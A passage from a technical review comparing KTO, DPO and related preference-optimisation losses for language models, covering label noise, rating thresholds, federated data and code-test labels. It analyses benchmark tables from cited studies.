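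Robust DPO needs an estimate of ε, which developers rarely have. Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate does not harm their loss's optimum, assuming one answer in every pair is truly better for everyone. In practice, however, the robust losses tested in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) did slightly worse than DPO at low noise and better at high noise.

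The length of training may explain why robust DPO appeared useless in the experiment by Nishimori and colleagues. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares the methods on UltraFeedback after one and two passes, using a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The win rates are against a DPO model trained for two passes on clean labels, so 50 means a method did as well as that model.

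| Passes | Loss | Lowest flip rate | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | DPO | 33.6 | 30.1 | 26.4 |
| One | Conservative DPO | 32.7 | 29.5 | 25.7 |
| One | Robust DPO | 34.1 | 30.1 | 26.8 |
| Two | DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Two | Conservative DPO | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Two | Robust DPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |

After one pass, robust DPO and DPO were practically tied. After two passes, robust DPO led by 3.5 to 5.5 points and nearly matched clean training at the lowest flip rate. The gradient suggests that the correction has little effect early in training, when $u$ is close to zero for every pair. The added constant then only enlarges every push by the same factor, and optimisers such as Adam cancel most of that. The correction starts to matter when DPO has learned the easy pairs and its remaining large pushes come from the flipped ones.

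Conservative DPO came last throughout, as expected from its double counting. It also trailed DPO by about nine points or more at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). An experiment that compares KTO only with plain or conservative DPO would therefore make KTO look better than it is.

Some methods presented as robust to label noise perform better at every noise level. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Mistral Instruct on UltraFeedback with their method, GAPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking is easily disturbed. It beat SimPO by 3.6 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with the original labels and by 2.7 with 20% of the labels flipped. GAPO's weights only weakly separated right labels from wrong ones. Of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30% were flipped, compared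 with 20% overall. KTO uses a different signal to detect suspicious labels but faces the same difficulty, because a model has little basis for identifying wrong labels in its first pass through the data.

### KTO and DPO on the same imperfect data

A few studies trained KTO and DPO on the same imperfect data, but without controlled label flips. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained both on UltraFeedback for one pass, using a version of KTO that takes pairs, and compared each model's answers with the DPO model's. Across three models and seven benchmarks, KTO won 52.1% of comparisons on average and led in 11 of 21 cases. Almost all the advantage came from Phi-2, on which KTO averaged 56.7%. It averaged 49.0% and 50.7% on the two Qwen models.

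Two paired methods designed for noise did better. The method introduced in *ROPO* (2024), which combines DPO's loss with KTO's curve and filters out suspicious pairs, averaged 56.9%. PLC-DPO averaged 59.0%. It uses the model's own ranking to classify each label as right, flipped or close to a tie, and then reinforces the label, reverses it or shrinks the gap between the two responses. Both results favour correcting a paired loss over switching to KTO, though Cho, Ahn and Yun had more reason to tune their own method, PLC-DPO, than the other methods.

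*SeaPO* (2025) is closer to the case where one label in a pair is wrong and the other is right. Each prompt had four answers, and the researchers chose the rejected one at random from the three that were not preferred, so some rejected answers were correct. On this data, DPO's average score fluctuated while KTO's improved modestly. When the researchers put errors into the rejected answers, DPO gained almost four points. This fits the claim that DPO is hurt more by unreliable negatives, although KTO did best on the improved data as well.

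With very clean labels, the order reversed. *PORT* (2024) paired correct solutions to maths problems with copies in which digits had been altered, so the rejected solution was wrong by construction. After extensive tuning of each method, DPO scored 58.9% on GSM8K and KTO 54.6%, a gap of just over two standard errors. This agrees with the prediction by Ethayarajh and colleagues that DPO does better when noise is low. It fits less well with the suggestion by Meng and colleagues that paired losses harm mathematical performance when two solutions differ by a single digit, because these pairs were of that kind.

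### Data from many separate clients

In federated learning, each client, such as a hospital or a phone, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to a central server, which combines them. The clients' data can differ greatly. *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Spadea and Seneviratne, 2025) compares KTO with DPO in this setting. It starts from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned Llama, and uses real conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Each client holds one user's conversations.

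They tried seven ways of combining the clients' changes and scored the results on three benchmarks: the first turns of MT-Bench, the Vicuna instruction-following questions, and AdvBench, which measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. KTO beat DPO in all 21 comparisons. Its average lead was 0.37 points out of 10 on MT-Bench, 0.47 out of 10 on Vicuna, and 2.1 percentage points on AdvBench.

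They then shuffled the split examples among the clients, so the good and bad answers to a prompt usually ended up on different clients. DPO can't train on such data. KTO still beat the DPO models trained on the original arrangement in 20 of the 21 comparisons. This is evidence that KTO doesn't need both answers on the same client. But the full collection still contained a good and a bad answer to every prompt, so the experiment doesn't test prompt mismatch.

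The 21 wins are weaker evidence than they look because they share one starting model, one dataset and the same test questions. If KTO's settings happened to suit this model better, it would win every comparison. JudgeLM-13B, a fairly small open model, scored two of the benchmarks, and there were no error bars. Spadea and Seneviratne also flipped no labels, and the differences between clients are not label noise, so their results are little evidence of robustness to errors, although votes from the public surely contain some.

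### Biased raters

Random errors partly cancel, but a consistent bias doesn't. If raters always choose the longer answer, they mislabel every pair in which the shorter answer is better.

Cho, Kim and Kim simulated a bias toward shorter answers in Anthropic-HH by flipping labels according to the lengths of the two answers. With 20% or more of the labels flipped, Dr. DPO, Wu and colleagues' robust loss, ranked test pairs less accurately than plain DPO. Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model fits poorly, and once the model has learned the bias, those are the pairs with correct labels. KTO also gives little weight to examples that contradict what the model has learned, so it could fail in the same way, but nobody seems to have tested it under such a length bias.

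Harsh or lenient raters also cause systematic errors, mainly in single labels, because a comparison needs no fixed standard. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) suggests that a uniform shift matters little when a method learns from graded ratings. With shifted ratings, a reward model's average accuracy was between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 without noise. A thumbs-up button has only two levels, so a similar shift changes the label itself.

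### Divided raters and circular preferences

Annotators disagree partly out of carelessness and partly because their tastes differ. Both lower the agreement rates for Anthropic-HH (about 63%) and MT-Bench (a little over 80%), and one vote per pair isn't enough to separate the two causes. If 20% of people hold the opposite view on some topic and one random person labels each pair, the data looks the same as if someone had flipped 20% of the labels.

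When raters disagree, a correction for noise treats the minority as mistaken. With ε at 0.2, robust DPO treats an 80–20 vote as unanimous and has no finite optimum, so it favours the majority's answer without limit, as KTO does. In the 60–40 vote discussed earlier, with β at 0.1, robust DPO would multiply the odds of the majority's answer by about 1,000, compared with 58 for DPO. Flip experiments can't show whether this is desirable, because they count every flipped label as an error. A test would need separate results for each group of raters, which none of the experiments above reported for KTO and DPO.

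Random flips can produce circular preferences, but only if people compare at least three answers to the same prompt. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and each of the three comparisons is flipped with probability ε. The chance of a cycle is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, or 16% at a flip rate of 20%. Experiments with one pair per prompt contain no cycles, however many labels the researchers flip, so they cannot test the claim that KTO handles cycles better. Measuring how often real raters produce cycles also requires all three comparisons.

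Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that intransitive feedback helps explain why KTO beat DPO on UltraFeedback. This is unlikely because the pairs come from numerical scores, and if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C. The same applies to SHP's vote counts. Noise remains a possible reason for KTO's lead on UltraFeedback, since GPT-4's scores can be wrong.

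## Rated datasets turned into thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels

Most of the single labels in the experiments so far came from splitting preference pairs. Researchers can imitate thumbs-up data more closely by labeling rated answers good or bad according to their scores. Jung and colleagues did this in two versions of their BCO paper. In the 2024 version, KTO failed to improve a small model on two of three simulated datasets. In the 2025 version, KTO beat DPO only on the smaller models. Both results depend on the score cutoff between good and bad, and KTO's settings may have hurt its performance.

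### Where to draw the line

Suppose raters score six answers from 1 to 5, two for each of three prompts. The two recipes get 5 and 4, the two draft emails get 4 and 3, and the two pieces of tax advice get 3 and 2. The table shows what five simple rules do with these six answers.

| Rule | Good | Bad | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a 5 is good | Recipe 5 | Recipe 4, both emails, both tax answers | 1:5 |
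| 4 or more is good | Both recipes, email 4 | Email 3, both tax answers | 3:3 |
| 3 or more is good | Both recipes, both emails, tax 3 | Tax 2 | 5:1 |
| Above the prompt's average is good | Recipe 5, email 4, tax 3 | Recipe 4, email 3, tax 2 | 3:3 |
| As the second rule, but drop the 3s | Both recipes, email 4 | Tax 2 | 3:1 |

The second and fourth rules give the same ratio but label two answers differently. A fixed cutoff at 4 labels both recipes good and both tax answers bad, which is prompt mismatch. A separate cutoff for each prompt removes the mismatch, but here it amounts to splitting pairs, and it needs at least two rated answers per prompt. It also labels a recipe rated 4 as bad and tax advice rated 3 as good.

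Class weights can't correct a badly chosen cutoff between good and bad ratings. If only a 5 counts as good, KTO's designers would recommend a weight between 5 and 7.5 on the one good example. That balances the two classes, but training still lowers the probability of the recipe rated 4.

People seem to draw the line much lower than that. *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts* (2016) cites an experiment in which users generally converted ratings of 1 and 2 into thumbs-down and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 into thumbs-up, as in the third rule.

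Raters also use the same scale differently. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people and GPT-3.5 Turbo score the same answers from 1 to 7. People gave a large share of the answers a 7, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a 7 to fewer than 5%. If only a 7 counted as a thumbs-up, the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down labels would depend largely on the choice of rater. A developer could instead compare each score with that rater's own average, but if one rater happened to see better answers, the labels would no longer reflect that difference.

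Dropping the middle scores removes the labels most likely to be wrong. In the same study, one person's rating differed from the rounded average of three other people's ratings by 1.08 points on average, enough to move many answers across any cutoff between thumbs-up and thumbs-down. But dropping these scores can make prompt mismatch worse, as in the example, where it leaves no email labeled bad and no tax advice labeled good.

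For scored feedback, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a gentler option, which is to keep every answer but give more weight to those far from the cutoff. With the cutoff at 3.5 and weights equal to distance, the recipe rated 5 and the tax advice rated 2 each get a weight of 1.5, and the other four answers get 0.5. If a rater gives a 3 to an answer that deserved a 4, the wrong label then does a third as much harm as a wrong label on an answer rated 5 or 2. *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (2024) describes a variant for split pairs that weights both answers based on the difference between their rewards.

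### Simulated thumbs from UltraFeedback

The 2024 version of the BCO paper used UltraFeedback's helpfulness scores, counting a 5 as thumbs-up and anything lower as thumbs-down, the strictest rule in the table. It used one model's answers at a time, similar to a deployed product where users rate the answers of a single model.

The good labels came mostly from chat prompts and the bad ones from question-answering prompts. The strict cutoff for a good label probably contributed to this, since a model may often answer factual questions decently but rarely perfectly.

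KTO failed to improve StableLM-2-1.6B over its SFT version on two of the three datasets. When only a quarter of the data had both a good and a bad label for the same prompt, KTO did worse than the SFT model on one task. This is the most direct evidence that KTO can struggle with data resembling thumbs-up clicks, but BCO's designers ran the test themselves, and they used the same learning rate for every method, which may have been too low for KTO. A low rate could by itself explain why KTO barely improved a model, but not why it made one worse.

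### How BCO corrects for different prompts

BCO reweights the bad examples so that their mix of prompts matches that of the good ones, as its bound on the DPO loss requires. Let $p_+(x)$ be how often a prompt appears among the good examples and $p_-(x)$ how often it appears among the bad ones. Each bad example then needs the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)}=\frac{P(\text{up}\mid x)}{P(\text{down}\mid x)}\cdot\frac{n_-}{n_+},$$

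where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. The second form follows from Bayes' rule and is the useful one, because a developer can estimate how likely a prompt is to get a thumbs-up without modelling the prompts themselves.

For example, suppose users rate 100 recipes and 100 pieces of tax advice, and approve of 80 recipes and 20 pieces of advice. The bad examples are the other 20 recipes and 80 pieces of advice. Each bad recipe gets a weight of 4 and each bad piece of advice a weight of 1/4, so together they count as 80 recipes and 20 pieces of advice, the same mix as the good examples. To reach a low loss, the model then has to tell good recipes from bad ones, not just recipes from tax advice.

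The correction weights the labels unevenly, which leaves the 100 bad labels with about as much statistical precision as 31 equally weighted ones. It also reduces the influence of complaints about tax advice, where the model most needs to improve. If users never approve of any answer to some kind of prompt, complaints about those answers get zero weight.

In an ablation in the 2024 version, a reduced form of BCO had a win rate of 12.18%, and the full method had 16.16%. The gain supports BCO's remedies, but it doesn't show that KTO's loss has the wrong shape for such data. Training with KTO's loss multiplied by the same prompt weights would separate the effect of the weights from that of the classifier loss.

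### Why the reference point matters

BCO's other remedy is the reward shift δ, which can be negative, unlike KTO's reference point. Jung and colleagues argue that the floor at zero keeps KTO too close to the reference model.

They argue that the average implicit reward of the reference model's own responses starts at zero and turns negative as soon as the trained model differs from the reference model. After SFT on the preferred answers, the responses in the data resemble the reference model's own, so their average reward should also fall.

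Suppose good answers have an average reward of −2 and bad ones −8, after multiplication by β. BCO's shift is then −5, halfway between them, so both groups are 3 units from the shift on the correct side and get an equally weak push of 0.047, in multiples of β. With KTO's reference point at zero, a good answer gets an upward push of 0.105 and a bad one a downward push of only 0.0003. Most of KTO's training therefore goes into raising the good answers back to their old probability, although the model already ranks the two groups correctly.

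Measurements by Jung and colleagues fit this account. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Capybara preference dataset, KTO's reference point fell to zero early and stayed there. They also found that KTO ended up about as close to the reference model as a plain classifier without the shift, while BCO and DPO moved further from it. Answer lengths followed the same pattern. A 3-billion-parameter Llama trained on Capybara wrote an average of 323 tokens after KTO and 324 after the plain classifier, compared with 387 after DPO and 417 after BCO.

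Staying close to the reference model isn't always a disadvantage, and could partly explain why KTO has sometimes preserved mathematical ability better than DPO. KTO might have moved further from the reference model with a lower β or a higher learning rate, but Jung and colleagues held both fixed, with β at 0.1.

### The published version, with human ratings

Jung and colleagues changed the experiments when they published the paper at the ACL conference in July 2025. They dropped the simulated UltraFeedback clicks and the prompt reweighting, and added HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings whose prompts mostly come from real conversations with chatbots. They also tested newer models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

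HelpSteer2 has two answers per prompt, each scored from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. A score of 4 counted as thumbs-up and anything lower as thumbs-down, which is again the strictest possible threshold. For DPO, the higher-scored answer was paired with the lower-scored one, and ties were discarded. All three methods trained on the answers to the same prompts, either as 7,221 pairs or as 14,442 single examples, of which 38.65% were labelled thumbs-up.

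GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with answers from the dataset, and BCO had a higher win rate than DPO on all four models. KTO beat DPO only on the two 3-billion-parameter models. Jung and colleagues conclude that converting ratings directly into binary labels can work better than building pairs from them.

The data contained much less prompt mismatch than the 2024 simulation. With ties removed, two answers to one prompt can't both have the top score, so each of the roughly 5,580 good examples must be paired with a bad one. The other 1,640 or so prompts (23%) have two bad answers. On those, DPO still learns which answer is better, while KTO and BCO train the model to make both less likely. The experiment is therefore a good test of thresholding against pairing, but a poor substitute for feedback with one answer per prompt.

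KTO may also have had the wrong class weights. To correct for the imbalance, the appendix sets $\lambda_U$, the weight on bad examples, to 1.58. But bad examples were already the majority, so the good ones should have had the larger weight. If the experiments used the printed setting, it lowered the effective ratio of good to bad examples from 0.63 to 0.40, while KTO's designers recommend a ratio between 1 and 1.5. KTO would then have raised the probability of a type of answer only if more than 61% of its labels were good. BCO didn't have this problem because its data was balanced by repeating good examples. The value could be a misprint, but if it isn't, the comparison is weak evidence of how KTO performs when properly weighted.

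Jung and colleagues also trained two instruction-tuned models on HelpSteer2 and tested them on standard chat benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled, and the post-training figures for AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench are averages over three random seeds.

| Model | Test | Before | DPO | KTO | BCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 20.9 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 28.6 |
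| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 26.9 | 29.5 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MT-Bench | 8.28 | 8.17 | 8.24 | 8.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 28.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 47.7 | 47.8 | 47.8 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | MT-Bench | 8.43 | 8.40 | 8.30 | 8.59 |

On AlpacaEval 2, KTO raised Llama's score half as much as DPO did and lowered Qwen's by about three points. For both models, the gap between KTO and DPO is larger than the spread between seeds. The Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of about two points either way, so BCO's lead over DPO there could be due to chance. None of the three methods improved Qwen's AlpacaEval 2 score, which suggests that HelpSteer2 had little useful training data for that model.

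BCO got good results with the same labels as KTO, so thresholding is unlikely to have been KTO's main problem. The difference in results comes from the shape of the loss, the reference point or the settings.

### What pairs built from ratings lose

DPO's training pairs in these experiments also came from ratings, and two answers with the same rating can't form a pair, even if both are excellent. Ties made up 40.8% of answer pairs in the human ratings collected by Bansal and colleagues, and 57.4% in the ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Binary methods can train on tied answers because they label each answer separately, so Jung and colleagues took away some of these methods' natural advantage by removing ties.

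Pairs with different ratings can still be misleading. Bansal and colleagues also asked people to compare the same answers directly. People preferred the answer with the higher human rating 46% of the time, called a tie 30% of the time and preferred the other answer 24% of the time. Most of these disagreements involved answers of similar quality. But people also used different standards when rating and comparing, for instance penalising a dense answer when they rated it alone and then preferring it in a comparison.

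This affects testing as well as training. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. When people compared the chosen answers directly with a baseline, the win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the ratings model and to 45.1% with the comparisons model. When people rated the answers one at a time, the gain was slightly larger with the ratings model, at 5.0 points against 4.3.

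The amount of training data doesn't explain this, because both models had about 25,000 examples after Bansal and colleagues removed the tied comparisons. Most benchmarks of KTO and DPO use direct comparisons, so they may slightly favour methods trained on comparisons. A product that shows one answer at a time is closer to the second test.

### Training on the score itself

Converting ratings into thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels or into pairs discards information. Thresholding gives scores of 1 and 3 the same label, and pairing records a one-point lead the same way as a four-point lead. Several methods avoid this by training on the score directly.

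In *UNA*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024) fit the implicit reward to a normalised score by minimising the squared difference between them. They trained four base models on HelpSteer2 in several forms, and made the binary labels by splitting pairs rather than using a threshold. The table gives averages over the seven tests they report, which cover truthfulness, instruction-following, common sense, knowledge and maths.

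| Base model | Before | DPO | KTO | UNA, binary labels | UNA, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.9 | 47.2 | 47.0 | 48.0 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8 | 47.6 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.3 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 44.4 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.5 | 56.0 | 56.4 | 55.3 | 61.4 |

Training on scores did best on every model, beating the next best method by 1.7 to 5.0 points. However, it used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, six times that of the other methods. Wang and colleagues chose these rates by a search, but the other methods hardly changed Gemma or Qwen, which is what would happen if their rate was too low. We therefore can't credit the whole lead to the extra information in the scores. KTO and DPO, which shared a learning rate and β, were within a point of each other on all four models.

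Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, compared KTO with a score-based method more directly. Their method, DRO-V, trains a second network to estimate a baseline $V(x)$ for each prompt, and then fits the model so that

$$r(x,y)-V(x)=\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the score and τ plays the role of β. The learned baseline stands in for the normalising sum $Z(x)$ that DPO cancels by pairing. An easy prompt on which most answers score well gets a high baseline, so a good score there counts for less. This also addresses prompt mismatch, without needing two answers per prompt.

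"Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment" compares DRO-V with KTO on T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback's scores. For KTO, an answer was labelled good if it scored above the average of its batch. PaLM 2, a Google language model, picked DRO-V's answers over KTO's in 63.4% of comparisons for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger one.

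KTO's moving threshold also adds noise to the labels. With batches of 32, the average varies between batches by about 0.18 standard deviations. An answer 0.1 standard deviations above the overall average would get a thumbs-down label in roughly 29% of batches, and its label could change between passes through the data. A fixed threshold at the overall average would have avoided this.

Richemond and colleagues tuned KTO's regularisation, trying values of 0.1, 1 and 5. The highest, 5, worked best, so a larger value might have done better. DRO-V also trained on the full scores, while KTO had only thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. DRO-V can use such labels if a thumbs-up counts as a score of 1, and training it on KTO's labels would show how much of its lead comes from the method.

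Using a separate baseline for each prompt seems to help DRO-V. In an ablation that used a single baseline for the whole batch, as KTO does with its reference point, DRO-V's win rate over the SFT model fell from 76.6% to 72.1%.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO; Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) changes the scores so that no baseline has to be estimated. It samples several answers to each prompt from the reference model, scores them, and replaces a training answer's score with the share of those samples that score no higher. An answer that matches or beats nine samples out of ten gets 0.9. If the original scores are continuous, the new scores of the reference model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $Z(x)$ is a known constant, $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$.

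QRPO's formula also implies where to draw the line between good and bad answers. At β = 0.1, the optimal model makes the reference model's top answer to a prompt about ten times as likely as before, and a middle-ranked answer about 15 times less likely. An answer at about the 77th percentile keeps its old probability, so the line falls there. At β = 0.01, the line rises to about the 95th percentile, because a model that may move further from its starting point can concentrate on better answers. A strict threshold like BCO's can therefore be reasonable, but only relative to what the model usually achieves on the same prompt.

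Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, a method that fits differences between scores. They tested Llama 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and another chat dataset, trying more than 200 settings for each method, and QRPO matched or beat the other three. QRPO and REBEL, which use the scores, were less biased towards long answers than DPO and SimPO, which turn the same scores into preferences. The researchers did not test KTO, so it is unknown whether thresholding causes a similar bias.

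QRPO needs a reward model or another automatic scorer to rate the extra samples, so it can't train on human ratings alone. A developer with only one human score per prompt could still use DRO-V or UNA, or choose a threshold and train with KTO or BCO.

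## Results on code, translation, recommendation and image generation

A program either passes its tests or fails them, so labeling code as good or bad doesn't require choosing a cutoff, as it does with ratings. If every program a model writes for a problem passes, or every one fails, DPO has no pair to train on, but KTO can still train on each program. Comparisons on tasks like this often give KTO more training data than DPO, so a higher score for KTO doesn't necessarily mean that its loss is better.

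### Problems that yield no pair

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt and makes $k$ attempts. It produces at least one pair unless all the attempts pass or all fail, so the chance of a pair is

$$1-p^k-(1-p)^k.$$

With four attempts per problem and a 10% pass rate, all four attempts fail 65.6% of the time and almost never all pass, so about 34% of problems have both a passing and a failing attempt to pair.

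| Pass rate | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 88% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | Almost 100% |

These figures assume that all problems are equally hard. If difficulty varies, the same average pass rate gives fewer pairs. In the extreme case, a model that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass rate of 10% but produces no pairs.

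The programs that only KTO can use come from problems where the attempts all passed or all failed. With 100 problems and four attempts at each, a 10% pass rate gives about 40 passing programs and 360 failing ones. Nearly all the passing programs belong to the 34 problems that yield pairs. The other 66 problems add about 262 failures, which change the ratio of good to bad examples from 1:2.4 to 1:9. KTO lowers the probability of these failures but has no correct solution to the same problem whose probability it can raise. At a 90% pass rate, the extra programs are all correct, but they come from problems the model already solved on every attempt.

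Three training runs would separate the effect of the extra data from the effect of the loss: DPO on the pairs, KTO on the same pairs after splitting them, and KTO on all the data. None of the code studies below includes the run with KTO on the split pairs.

### Programs labelled by tests

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (August 2026) draws the data for DPO and KTO from one pool. Each model wrote eight programs for each of 5,018 problems, and the researchers ran each program on the tests supplied with its problem. They kept at most one passing and one failing program per problem. DPO used the problems that had both, and KTO used every program kept.

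They do not report the number of pairs, but it can be calculated from the totals for DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Its training set contained 6,573 programs, so 1,555 problems (31%) must have had one program of each kind. DPO could therefore use 3,110 programs, less than half of KTO's total. For the Qwen models, KTO also trained on 5,018 reference solutions, and it is unclear whether DPO did.

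HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python problems, and their "plus" versions add tests to the same problems. BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench are harder. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with the standard deviation across three training seeds where the researchers measured it.

| Test | Qwen 3B: start | DPO | KTO | KTO, three seeds | DeepSeek: start | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
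| HumanEval | 86.0 | 85.4 | 87.8 | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 79.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 79.9 | 81.1 | 83.5 | 82.7 ± 0.7 | 71.3 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| MBPP | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.3 ± 0.3 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| MBPP+ | 61.9 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 62.8 ± 0.3 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 64.0 |
| BigCodeBench Full | 35.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 36.4 ± 0.4 | 34.2 | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| BigCodeBench Hard | 10.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.3 ± 0.4 | 10.8 | 11.5 | 12.2 |
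| LiveCodeBench | 10.0 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 10.9 ± 0.6 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 12.7 |

On Qwen, DPO's score was within one standard deviation of KTO's average on five of the seven tests. KTO's average was higher on the other two, by 1.8 points on HumanEval and 1.6 on HumanEval+, which is more than the variation between seeds. But 1.8 points is only three HumanEval problems, and DPO had a single seed. On DeepSeek, the two methods tied on four tests and differed by at most 0.7 points on the rest. KTO had no measurable advantage on DeepSeek even with twice as many programs and twice the learning rate of DPO.

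KTO did better in an earlier study. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *PLUM*, had GPT-4 write tests for programming questions and sampled 20 programs per question from each model they trained. They dropped questions that no program solved, so KTO did not get the many failed programs from those questions. For DPO, they randomly paired passing programs with failing ones and discarded the surplus. If four of the 20 programs passed, DPO would get four pairs, or eight programs, while KTO would get all 20.

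The table averages scores on HumanEval, MBPP and their plus versions. The SFT column shows training on the same passing programs that KTO used.

| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen 1.5 Chat | 76.8 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder Instruct | 71.8 | 70.1 | 74.9 | 76.2 |
| Magicoder-DS | 66.1 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| Magicoder-S-DS | 71.9 | 70.6 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
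| OpenCodeInterpreter-DS | 71.8 | 71.7 | 74.9 | 75.3 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-CL | 64.9 | 58.2 | 64.7 | 65.9 |

KTO led DPO on five of the six models, by 1.5 points on average across all six. The printed DPO average for DeepSeek-Coder is 77.4, which would put DPO ahead on that model, but the four underlying scores average 74.9. Zhang and colleagues give no error ranges. If we treat the two scores for each model as independent, the standard error of their difference is roughly 2.7 points, and only the gap on Magicoder-DS is larger. KTO's lead on most of the models is some evidence in its favor, although the six comparisons are not fully independent because they share training questions and tests.

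KTO also beat SFT on every model, so the passing programs alone can't explain its results. But the comparison doesn't show whether the surplus failures helped, because KTO would have had some failures to learn from even without them. KTO's lead over DPO disappeared on a harder set of 180 LeetCode problems, where DPO solved two more with CodeQwen and KTO solved one more with Magicoder-DS.

### When the tests are wrong

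In *DSTC*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used no outside tests. They had StarCoder2-15B-Instruct write several programs and tests for each instruction, then ran every program against every test. The good example was the program that passed the most tests, together with the hardest test it passed. The bad example was a weak program with an easy test it failed. Appending the test to the program makes the label true in the narrow sense that the program does pass or fail that test, even if the test is wrong.

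KTO also kept instructions with a good example but no bad one. Their number is unreported, so the ratio of good to bad examples is unknown, though it must have been at least 1:1.

| Training data | Method | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 72.0 | 62.2 | 47.5 |
| Without DSTC | DPO | 70.1 | 62.2 | 47.8 |
| Without DSTC | KTO | 62.8 | 54.3 | 45.2 |
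| With DSTC | DPO | 74.4 | 66.5 | 49.2 |
| With DSTC | KTO | 73.8 | 66.5 | 49.3 |

With DSTC's data, the two methods performed almost equally. Without it, the model trained with KTO solved 15 fewer HumanEval problems than the starting model, while the one trained with DPO solved three fewer. KTO's larger drop is surprising given its reputation for tolerating bad labels, but the kind of error may explain it. When Liu and colleagues checked the data with tests from a much larger model, only 45.1% of the "good" programs were correct, as were 23.1% of the "bad" ones. In 26.2% of pairs, the "good" program was correct and the "bad" one was not.

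These three figures imply that both programs were correct in 18.9% of pairs, and that only the "bad" one was correct in 4.2%. So 55% of the programs labelled "good" were incorrect, but only about 4% of the pairs were in the wrong order. In most pairs, the programs were either both correct or both incorrect, so DPO raised the probability of one program and lowered that of a similar one. When an incorrect program labelled "good" has no partner, there is no such decrease to offset the error. If the run without DSTC included many of these unpaired programs, they could have hurt KTO without affecting DPO. However, each method was run only once, with slightly different values of β, and no error ranges were given.

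### Labels for parts of an answer

A single label can also apply to part of an answer. The function-level study split each program into functions, wrote tests for each function, and used a KTO loss on the functions as well as the usual one on the whole program. It adapted the idea from Step-KTO, a 2025 method for mathematics that combines KTO with labels on each reasoning step. Step-KTO takes those labels from a trained reward model because reasoning steps have no tests to run.

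The function labels raised the average score over three seeds from 11.3% to 12.8% on BigCodeBench Hard and from 10.9% to 12.3% on LiveCodeBench. Both gains exceed the variation between seeds, though the first is only about two problems out of 148. The averages on the other five tests changed by no more than 0.2 points. Both versions trained on the same programs, so the gains came from the more detailed labels.

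The labels also seem to mark the functions that cause the failures. Replacing the functions that failed their tests with reference versions fixed 74.9% of failing programs, compared with 32.9% when the researchers replaced the same number of functions at random. They then tried labels from GPT-5.4 mini, which agreed with the tests on 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones. With these labels, the score on BigCodeBench Hard fell below that of ordinary KTO, so a language model that wrongly rejects so much correct code is evidently a poor substitute for running the code.

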